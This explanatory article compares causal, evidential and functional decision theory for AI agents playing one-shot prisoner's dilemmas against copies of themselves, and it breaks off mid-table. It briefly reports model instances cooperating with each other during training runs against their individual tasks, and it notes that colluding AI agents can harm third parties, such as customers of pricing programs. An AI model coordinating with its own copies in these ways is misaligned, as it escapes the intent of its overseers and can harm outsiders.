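# Decision theories for cooperation among AI agents in prisoner's dilemmas

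## The game, and what an agent must assume about itself

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, came up with the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), much of the recent literature is about finding conditions under which the players would or should cooperate.

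One possible reason to cooperate is that the two players think alike. Philosophers usually discuss this with imaginary people, such as the "psychological twins" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions on somebody's behalf, and two of them can be copies of the same program, so for them the case can be real. Decision theories differ on whether this similarity is a reason to cooperate, and what they recommend depends partly on what the agent knows about itself.

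### The payoffs

The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use the same payoffs in their experiments on language models.

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. To reach this conclusion, the agent needs to know its own payoffs but nothing about the other player's character, plans or intelligence.

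A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this table. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. The definition assumes that the other player's choice stays the same when the agent's changes. This seems harmless for two strangers, but whether it holds for two copies of one program is in dispute.

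Whatever the other player does, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own payoff in the table by 1 (from 3 to 2, or from 1 to 0) and raises the other player's by 2 (from 0 to 2, or from 1 to 3). If both cooperate, each therefore gets 1 more than if both defect.

These numbers are utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how gambles give such numbers a meaning. If an agent values an outcome exactly as much as a fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 3 and 1, that outcome has utility 2. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative distances between utilities are not.

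Utilities already cover everything the agent wants, so kindness changes the game rather than solving the dilemma. Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and an agent values each dollar the other agent gets at a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own. Cooperating costs it $1 and gives the other agent $2, which it values at 2*w* dollars. If *w* is more than one half, cooperating dominates and the agent is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

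*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent incidents in which instances of OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that did not maximise an individual instance's chance of completing its task. The instances may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or had goals that a similar instance's success would also serve, or near-duplicates may simply find it easy to coordinate. Cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence about how an agent reasons. An agent that values the group's success for its own sake should keep helping a copy even when their rewards conflict, while an agent that helps only because the copy shares its goals should stop.

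### Playing once and playing many times

The best-known way out of the dilemma is to play it repeatedly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Let γ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets 2 in every round, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). With the payoffs above, cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is one half or more, so two patient players can cooperate indefinitely out of self-interest.

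Repetition offers an escape from mutual defection only if the players don't know which round is last. If they do know, both defect in that round because neither can be punished later. Cooperating in the round before it then gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not play this way over their hundred rounds. John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, replied that their play did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational.

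A one-shot game has no later round in which players can punish defection. Some real encounters are one-shot (Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is nuclear war), and AI agents may face more of them than people do. An agent created for one task and then deleted has no reputation to protect. Perrault and Wilder add that an agent may have several future continuations, or none that it regards as specially its own, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate even in repeated play. If such agents care only about their own payoffs, they need some other reason to cooperate.

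### Why the choices of AI agents may be linked

Classical game theory treats the players as separate deciders whose choices are independent unless they communicate or see a common signal. This approximates two people in separate cells fairly well, but it fits software poorly because people routinely copy software. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a clear example in which different users start copies, or near-copies, of one agent to act for them, and the copies then meet. Kundu and colleagues point out that even agents that are not copies or near-copies may share a design, run on the same language model, or run on different models whose developers trained them on overlapping data.

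Agents can also be alike without a common origin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory of agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict. It distinguishes a shared creation process from convergent solutions, where two agents that learned separately can come to handle a task the same way because the task rewards it.

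*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike today's models are in practice by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name something in each of twelve categories, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Each model was queried 50 times per category. When there was no incentive to match, two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for two people. The average over all pairs of models was 36 percent. The rate for copies of the same model ranged from 28 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 92 percent for Google's Gemma 3. When the instructions rewarded *different* answers, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

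The experiment is evidence against assuming independence by default, though naming a city is very different from choosing whether to defect, and the data date from November 2025. Linked choices can also be harmful, because cooperation between AI agents can hurt third parties, as when the pricing programs of rival firms collude against their customers.

### Decision theories and the evidential link

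A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and utilities and returns an act. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.6, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and defecting has 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Defecting would be ahead by 1 at any other probability too.

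That calculation used the same 0.6 for both acts. An agent that faces its own likeness may have two different numbers, one for the case in which it cooperates and one for the case in which it defects. The difference between them is the *evidential link*, written Δ:

Δ = P(other cooperates | agent cooperates) − P(other cooperates | agent defects)

The bar means "given that". If the agent's act is no evidence about the other's, Δ is 0. If the two acts are certain to match, and the agent might still choose either, Δ is 1. If the other agent tends to do the opposite, Δ is negative. An agent using evidential decision theory includes both probabilities in the sum, one using causal decision theory counts only what its act causes, and one using functional decision theory considers what would follow if every instance of its decision procedure gave the same output.

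Δ does not measure how similar two agents are, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent chooses by a weighted random draw, much as a language model usually samples its words. Its training has left it with either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of cooperating, and it considers the two equally likely. Its opponent is a copy with the same weighting, but makes its own separate draw.

The chance that both cooperate is half of 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1, which comes to 0.41. The agent's overall chance of cooperating is 0.5, so given that it cooperates, the copy cooperates with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Given that it defects, the same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.18, so Δ = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

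Suppose the agent reads its own test records and learns that its weighting is the 90 percent one. It then expects the copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever its own draw is, so Δ falls to 0.

| What the agent believes about its weighting | P(other cooperates), given that it cooperates | P(other cooperates), given that it defects | Δ | Chance that the two acts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
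| 90% or 10%, even odds | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 82% |

The two agents are equally alike across the rows and match equally often. The link between their acts disappears because the agent no longer needs its own act as a clue to the weighting it shares with its copy.

The same caution applies to the agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured, which they define as the probability that two independent draws match. Someone who already knew how often a model answers "Paris" would learn nothing about the second run from seeing the first. High agreement makes a link between runs possible, but the strength of that link depends on what the agent does not yet know.

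### Three things an agent may know about itself

The example mixed several kinds of self-knowledge, which are worth distinguishing because theories and experiments on AI agents differ in which ones they assume.

An agent may know *what it will do*. This self-prediction can be vague or certain. Many artificial agents don't predict their own acts. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and reward, the agent predicts at most its surroundings, not the acts its *policy* will produce (the policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that gives the probability of each act in each situation). Meulemans and colleagues instead have the agent predict its own acts together with everything else. But if an agent is already certain that it will cooperate, defection has probability zero, and the second term of Δ, which is conditional on defection, has no value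 under the usual definition of conditional probability.

An agent may know *what procedure it runs*, meaning its code, its weights (the numbers in the network set by training), or the decision rule they implement. This is different from knowing what it will do, since a program can have a full copy of its own code and still have no faster way to learn its decision than to make it. Conversely, the test records in the example gave the agent an excellent forecast of its decision but no information about how it works inside.

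Finally, an agent may know *how its procedure relates to the other player's*. Perrault and Wilder separate two forms of this belief, likeness in mechanism, such as shared weights, and likeness in behaviour or goals. Neither guarantees the other, since agents with identical weights can act differently when their users give them different instructions, and models from different companies often give the same answer despite sharing no weights. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, the same numerical compression of its weights, the same surrounding software and the same prompt. An agent that cooperates because it wrongly takes its opponent for a twin may get 0 when defecting would have earned it 1.

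For Δ to be nonzero, the agent must believe something about the relation, or its own act would be no evidence about anyone else's. It need not know its procedure. Someone could tell it truthfully that its opponent is an exact, deterministic copy in the same situation, and it could then be sure that the two acts will match without knowing how either agent decides. It must also be uncertain about its own act, and the uncertainty must be about something it shares with its opponent. An agent that knows its weighting is 90 percent is still unsure what its next draw will be, but that uncertainty concerns only its own draw, which its copy does not share.

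## Two exact copies: the causal and evidential answers

Suppose somebody copies an AI agent exactly, gives the two copies identical inputs in separate rooms, and has them play the prisoner's dilemma once. The agents are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same act. Each knows all this and cares only about its own payoff. Either both will cooperate and get 2 each, or both will defect and get 1 each. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this case, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, since Robert Nozick described it in 1969.

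Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the copies cooperate, because an agent that cooperates is sure to get 2 and an agent that defects is sure to get 1. Under causal decision theory (CDT), they defect, because an agent can't affect what the other copy does and gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other copy does.

### The two calculations

Both theories recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they use different probabilities to work it out. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes the two rules in roughly this form, where a "state" is something the agent can't influence (here, what the other copy does) and Σ means a sum over the possible states:

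CDT: U(act) = Σ P(state) × utility(act, state)

EDT: V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × utility(act, state)

Start with CDT, and let *q* be the agent's probability that the copy cooperates. Then:

U(cooperate) = 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*

U(defect) = 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Defecting comes out ahead by exactly 1, whatever *q* is.

EDT needs two probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent does, and *d* the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects. Then:

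V(cooperate) = 2*c*

V(defect) = 3*d* + 1(1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*

The difference is 2(*c* − *d*) − 1. Since *c* − *d* is the evidential link Δ, EDT recommends cooperating when Δ is above 1/2 and defecting when it is below. If the probability of a match is *m* after either act, then *c* = *m* and *d* = 1 − *m*, so Δ = 2*m* − 1 and the agent cooperates when *m* is above 3/4.

| Probability of a match | Δ | V(cooperate) | V(defect) | EDT recommends |
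|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Defecting |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Either |
| 82% | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 | Cooperating |
| 100% | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Cooperating |

The 82 percent row is the earlier example of two copies that share an unknown weighting. Under EDT they cooperate too, so cooperation doesn't require perfect copies. The bottom row is the case of exact, deterministic copies.

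### A copy as a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

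CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. EDT recommends taking one box. Huttegger calculates that for an agent who thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can defect by taking $1,000 or cooperate by leaving it. Leaving the money earns a prisoner nothing, but it gives the other prisoner $1 million.

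Each prisoner can therefore reason as follows: I am offered a thousand, and I will also get a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand. Nothing I do now affects whether I get the million. The only difference in Newcomb's problem is that I get the million if and only if somebody *predicted* that I would leave my thousand.

Lewis removes this difference in steps. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, provided the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's situation and observes what it does. Some replicas are better than others, and the most readily available one is the other prisoner, a person in the same situation.

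Lewis conceded that a fellow prisoner is probably not a very exact replica, but showed that the two theories can disagree even when the replica is only slightly more reliable than chance. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The theories disagree whenever the agent's estimate of the replica's reliability, averaged over the two acts, is above (1 + *r*)/2. With Lewis's amounts, this threshold is 0.5005. In the table used here, defecting is worth 1 to the agent and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is the 3/4 found above.

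If the two problems are the same, a person who takes one box should also cooperate with a twin. Lewis took both boxes and would have defected, however certain he was that the two prisoners would decide alike. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined an agent with an exact double in another part of the universe. If the agent throws a stone, the double is guaranteed to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees results as well as real causation does. CDT counts only real causation, so calling the link quasi-causal only restates the disagreement.

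### Superrationality and Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) gave a different argument for cooperation in *Metamagical Themas*. If reasoning alone determines the right choice in a symmetric game, then all perfect reasoners will make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. They can therefore ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ and compare only everyone cooperating with everyone defecting. Everyone cooperating is better, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who count on the others to do the same, *superrational*.

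Hofstadter answered the complaint that this is voodoo with the example of a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. Someone who first gets 49, then finds the mistake and writes 39, revises their beliefs about the answers in the envelopes but does not think the answers themselves have changed. Similarly, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise its beliefs about what the other players have already done.

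Hofstadter also checked whether superrational players would do better by choosing at random. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p* and choose independently, the payoffs used here give each an average of 1 + *p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so they should cooperate for certain.

In 1983 Hofstadter tested the argument on twenty friends, with money from *Scientific American*. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. In his letter, Hofstadter told them that they were all about equally bright and forbade them to consult each other.

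Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep over it. He had wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's.

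The result contradicts Hofstadter's premise that bright people will all reason to the same answer, but it is little evidence for or against EDT. Suppose an evidential agent thinks the other player is equally likely to match its choice whether it cooperates or defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it cooperates only if it thinks the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty friends, 106 matched, or 56 percent. A friend who had guessed that figure correctly could have defected on evidential grounds.

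Hofstadter's premise is not needed to show that exact copies will make the same choice. They will do so even if both reason badly, as long as they make the same mistakes.

### Managing the news

Causal theorists object that EDT confuses signs of a good outcome with ways of producing one. Lewis called EDT "an irrational policy of managing the news" in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). The usual examples are medical. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for some harmless food. Declining the food would be good news about the gene but would not prevent the disease, so a person who likes the food should eat it. According to causal theorists, a copy that cooperates makes the same mistake as a person who declines the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a psychological twin as auspicious but not efficacious.

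The medical case is persuasive because almost everyone agrees about it, whereas people disagree about Newcomb's problem and the twins, so those two cases can't show by themselves that EDT goes wrong. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Lewis's charge but reject Newcomb's problem as proof of it. They point out that other theories give the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem, including functional decision theory, which also has exact copies cooperate.

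### Who ends up richer

Evidential theorists reply that their agents do better. Two copies that follow EDT get 2 each, while two that follow CDT get 1 each. Likewise, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem tend to get a million, and two-boxers a thousand. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argued in 2012 that CDT is therefore committed to an option that everyone can foresee will do worse.

Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money available. The same answer works for copies. A causal agent's copy defects, so the agent can get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, and it takes the 1. An evidential agent's copy cooperates, so the agent can get 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating, and it takes the 2. The evidential agent ends up richer because its opponent cooperates, even though it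 gives up 1 by cooperating itself.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops this reply in a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth, not having it. A copy that defects creates wealth in this sense, because it adds 1 to whatever payoff its opponent's act has left it.

Lewis did not think his answer should convince one-boxers, and called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show them that a predictor could make *any* kind of rationality unprofitable, including theirs. But suppose a predictor announces that it will put a million in the box for anyone who makes the choice that EDT condemns. The announcement makes that choice strong evidence of getting the million, so EDT now recommends it, contradicting the assumption that EDT condemns it. When choosing, an evidential agent can't expect the option it rejects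 to be the one that would make it rich.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) shows that an evidential agent can still lose predictably over a longer game. The agent sees how a fair coin landed, then publicly plays Up or Down. A predictor that has forecast the agent's strategy but can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. On heads, every theory recommends Up. On tails, EDT recommends Down, because an agent that plays Down can then expect 44, compared with 34 for one that plays Up. But playing Up on heads and Down on tails reveals the coin to the predictor, which ruins the agent's chance of the largest prize, 400, available only if the coin shows heads and the predictor guesses tails. The evidential agent averages 42 over the whole game. An agent that follows a causal theory by Gallow always plays Up, which reveals nothing about the coin, and averages 127.

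Weatherson argues that for almost any two theories, there are games in which each out-earns the other. Higher earnings in one game therefore don't show which theory is correct, and Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false or that Gallow's theory is true. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also holds that the argument from riches fails to resolve the debate. The two sides agree on the copies' payoffs but disagree about whether to compare the agent's acts with the other copy's act held fixed, or to compare pairs of cooperators with pairs of defectors.

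### Choosing before the copying

A causal agent may be able to avoid mutual defection if it can act early enough. Suppose it learns today that somebody will copy it tomorrow, and that the two copies will then play each other. It can change its own code so that it cooperates with its copies. Both players will inherit the change, so it *causes* both to cooperate, and CDT counts everything an act causes. If the agent cares about the players' payoffs as its own future payoffs, it expects 2 with the change and 1 without, and should give up anything less than 1 to make it.

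The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same position on Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to take one box when the time comes. This is consistent because cultivating the disposition and taking one box are different acts with different effects. But the change in disposition has to bind the agent. If the agent only plans to cooperate and can still reconsider, CDT will recommend defecting once the game begins.

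An hour after the copying, the same alteration would affect only one player. It would lower that player's payoff by 1, so CDT would advise against it. An agent that alters itself for causal reasons therefore has grounds to cooperate with copies made after the alteration, but not with older copies, even if they have since altered themselves in exactly the same way. EDT treats both kinds of copy alike, because the agent's choice is as good evidence of what an identically altered older copy will do as it is for a newer one.

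For a developer, the causal argument may be enough. Before releasing thousands of copies of an agent, a developer can cause them all to cooperate with each other, and can have purely causal reasons to want this. Whether each copy then acts rationally is a separate question.

### When the agent already knows its inclination

Under EDT, each copy cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent that knows itself well has this evidence before it acts. The act then adds no further evidence, and EDT recommends defecting, as causal decision theory does.

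Huttegger explains the idea by supposing that your little finger tickles exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have felt the tickle, or noticed its absence, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. The tickle *screens off* the act from the state, which means that P(state | tickle and act) = P(state | tickle). EDT, like CDT, then uses the same probabilities for both acts and recommends taking both boxes.

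Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Eells thought that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can always take the tickle's place. Something must cause both the choice and the correct prediction, and Eells assumed that this common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. On that assumption, an agent that knows its beliefs and desires already has all the information its act could give about the prediction.

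Among Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh reasoned much like this. He assumed that the others were thinking the same things he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of them would cooperate. Because he had already used his inclination as evidence about the others, he learned nothing more about them from his final choice, and he defected. The copy that reads its test records is in the same position. Once it knows that its weighting is 90 percent, *c* and *d* are both 0.9, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8. EDT then favors defecting by 1, just as CDT does.

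The argument needs an account of how an agent learns its inclination while it is still deciding. Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. The evidential link is strong while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of its choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that Δ = 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability that it will cooperate. Cooperating looks better when Δ is above 1/2, so when *p* is between about 15 and 85 percent. An agent that starts out undecided therefore moves towards cooperating until *p* reaches 85 percent. At that point the two acts look equally good, so the agent stays there and never becomes certain that it will cooperate. Only an agent that starts below 15 percent ends up certain to defect. In this model, reflection does not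 reliably lead EDT to the causal answer.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts look equally good. If it keeps learning more about its inclinations as it reflects, the link keeps shrinking, and the agent comes to the causal answer even if it leaned the other way at first. With the payoffs used here, the link only has to fall below 1/2 and stay there.

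This works for an agent that acts with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses fully determine its choice. It can fail when something hidden also affects the choice, for example if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. Lewis had made the related objection that the defence may work for fully rational agents that know themselves, but a decision theory should also advise agents that don't. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice. These objections apply especially to copies, because a hidden quirk in one copy is also in the other.

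The tickle defence suits copies that share an inclination better than exact, deterministic copies, which share every step of a fixed computation. As long as an agent is certain that its copy will act as it does, and unsure of its own act, Δ stays at 1 whatever the agent learns about its beliefs, desires or code. Self-knowledge can lower Δ only by making the agent think the copies might act differently, perhaps because each makes its own random draw, as language models usually do.

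Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in the book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), applies the tickle argument to the medical cases but not to twins. In the medical cases, the gene presumably works by producing a desire, and a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more by acting on it. EDT then lets the person eat the food, so the standard counterexample to EDT fails. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating and neither theory's answer is obviously wrong.

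Ahmed also attacks CDT directly in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, where an agent must choose between two bets on a proposition about the causes of its own choice. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more either way, so CDT recommends it. But Ahmed sets up the case so that an agent that takes Bet 1 is certain to lose and an agent that takes Bet 2 is certain to win. The case has the same structure as the dilemma between exact copies, where defecting gets an agent more whatever its copy does, yet every defector gets less than every cooperator. Some causal theorists have amended CDT in response to such examples, while others, including James Joyce, defend it as it stands.

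### When the agent is certain of its own act

CDT's formula still works for an agent that is sure what it will do. If the agent is certain that both copies will cooperate, *q* is 1, and the formula gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If it is certain that both will defect, *q* is 0, and the values are 0 and 1. CDT recommends defecting in both cases, so an agent that knows it follows CDT can't remain certain that it will cooperate. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act still looks best once the agent has chosen it. Between copies, only defecting passes this test. Jeffrey added the test to EDT to bring it closer to CDT, but later conceded that the two still disagree in some cases.

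EDT's formula cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because P(state | act) is then undefined. Lewis concluded that anyone still deliberating must lack some self-knowledge, whether of their beliefs, their desires or the standard of rationality they will follow. Isaac Levi went further and argued that agents should not assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Joyce disagreed, arguing that a free agent's decision itself gives it new evidence about what it will do.

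One mathematical fix is to give the unexpected act a tiny probability and take the limit as that probability goes to zero. Huttegger uses a limit of this kind. For the copies, the result depends on what the agent thinks would cause an unexpected defection. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will cooperate. If it could defect only because the program it shares with its copy works differently than it had believed, the copy would defect too. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so EDT recommends cooperating. If it could defect only through a glitch that doesn't affect the copy, the copy would still cooperate. Defecting is then worth 3, so EDT recommends defecting.

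## Two agents that run the same decision procedure: functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a third answer to the copies' dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Another agent that computes the same function on the same input gets the same output, so two exact copies that follow FDT cooperate.

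EDT can also recommend cooperation, but its reason for doing so disappears once an agent knows its own inclinations well enough. FDT's reason remains, but it requires the agent to know where else its decision function is being computed.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The calculators need not have a common origin, since aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. They say that the behaviour of both calculators *subjunctively depends* on the function they compute, which means that if the function had a different output, both displays would be different.

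An FDT agent considers whatever depends on the output of its decision function, including the effects of its act and the acts of its copies, but not coincidental correlations. For example, two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. The agent also leaves out the gene in the medical cases, because the gene does not compute the agent's decision.

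### The calculation

An FDT agent needs a model of the world made up of probabilities, P, and a graph, G, that shows what depends on what. One node in the graph stands for the output of the agent's own decision function, given P, G and the agent's observations, *x*. The agent then takes these steps:

1. It sets the node to one possible output, such as "cooperate".
2. It follows the arrows out of the node and recalculates everything that depends on it, including its own act and the acts of any other agent that computes the same function.
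3. It works out the expected utility of the result.
4. It does the same for every other possible output, then acts on the output with the highest expected utility.

As a formula:

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the agent's utility and E means "expected value". The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and means setting a variable directly and updating only what depends on it. On the left, FDT(P, G, *x*) is the act that the agent chooses. On the right, it is only the name of a node in the agent's model, which the agent can have without knowing the node's value.

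If the agents are exact copies, setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1 each, so FDT recommends cooperating. The payoffs of 3 and 0 cannot occur, because no setting of the node makes the copies act differently from each other.

Self-knowledge doesn't change this result. In the earlier case of copies that make separate random draws, EDT recommended defecting once an agent learned its 90 percent weighting. An FDT agent can treat the weighting itself as the output of its function. The best shared weighting is then to cooperate for certain, as in Hofstadter's calculation, whatever the agent has learned about its past behaviour. An agent that is certain it will cooperate can also still evaluate defecting. It sets the node to "defect", which changes its copy's act too, and calculates a payoff of 1.

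An agent may also be unsure whether its opponent runs the same function. Let *s* be its probability that the opponent does, and suppose that an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability *r*. Then:

Value of cooperating = 2[*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*]

Value of defecting = 1 + 2(1 − *s*)*r*

The difference is 2*s* − 1, so FDT recommends cooperating when *s* is above 1/2. EDT had the same threshold for Δ, but an agent can't estimate *s* only by counting how often two agents make the same choice. Two unrelated programs that each cooperate 90 percent of the time make the same choice 82 percent of the time, even though *s* = 0.

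### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail case to separate FDT from EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she got a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. In the letter, the predictor explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

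Suppose she gets the letter. If she pays, the house must be sound, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

FDT also recommends refusing. Whether she has termites doesn't depend on her decision function, but whether the letter arrives does. If the chance of termites is 10 percent and her function outputs "pay", she loses an average of $100,000 to termites. She also pays $1,000 in the 90 percent of cases where the house is sound and the letter comes, which adds an average of $900, for a total of $100,900. If her function outputs "refuse", she loses an average of only $100,000.

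*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI agent that trades stocks and assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's behavior from its source code sends a similar letter asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

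The tickle defence doesn't stop an evidential agent from paying here. Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge pays, unless it is already certain that it will refuse. The link between paying and termites comes from the conditions for sending the letter, not from an inclination the agent could notice in itself.

### What each theory holds fixed

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories by what each one changes in a graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows to whatever that variable directly affects. A *mechanised* graph adds a second node for each variable, which stands for the rule that sets it. For the agent's act, D, this rule is the agent's policy, written D̃. The theories then compute the following quantities, where U is utility:

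EDT: E(U | D = *d*, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D = *d*), observations)

FDT: E(U | do(D̃ = *d̃*))

In their version of the twin game, the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code. It knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both players, but it can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

We can imagine changing that policy in two ways. A *physical* change alters the compiled program on one machine only. FDT instead uses a *logical* change, which alters what the source code compiles to everywhere and so changes the opponent's policy too.

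| Theory | What the agent supposes | What changes as a result | What stays fixed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
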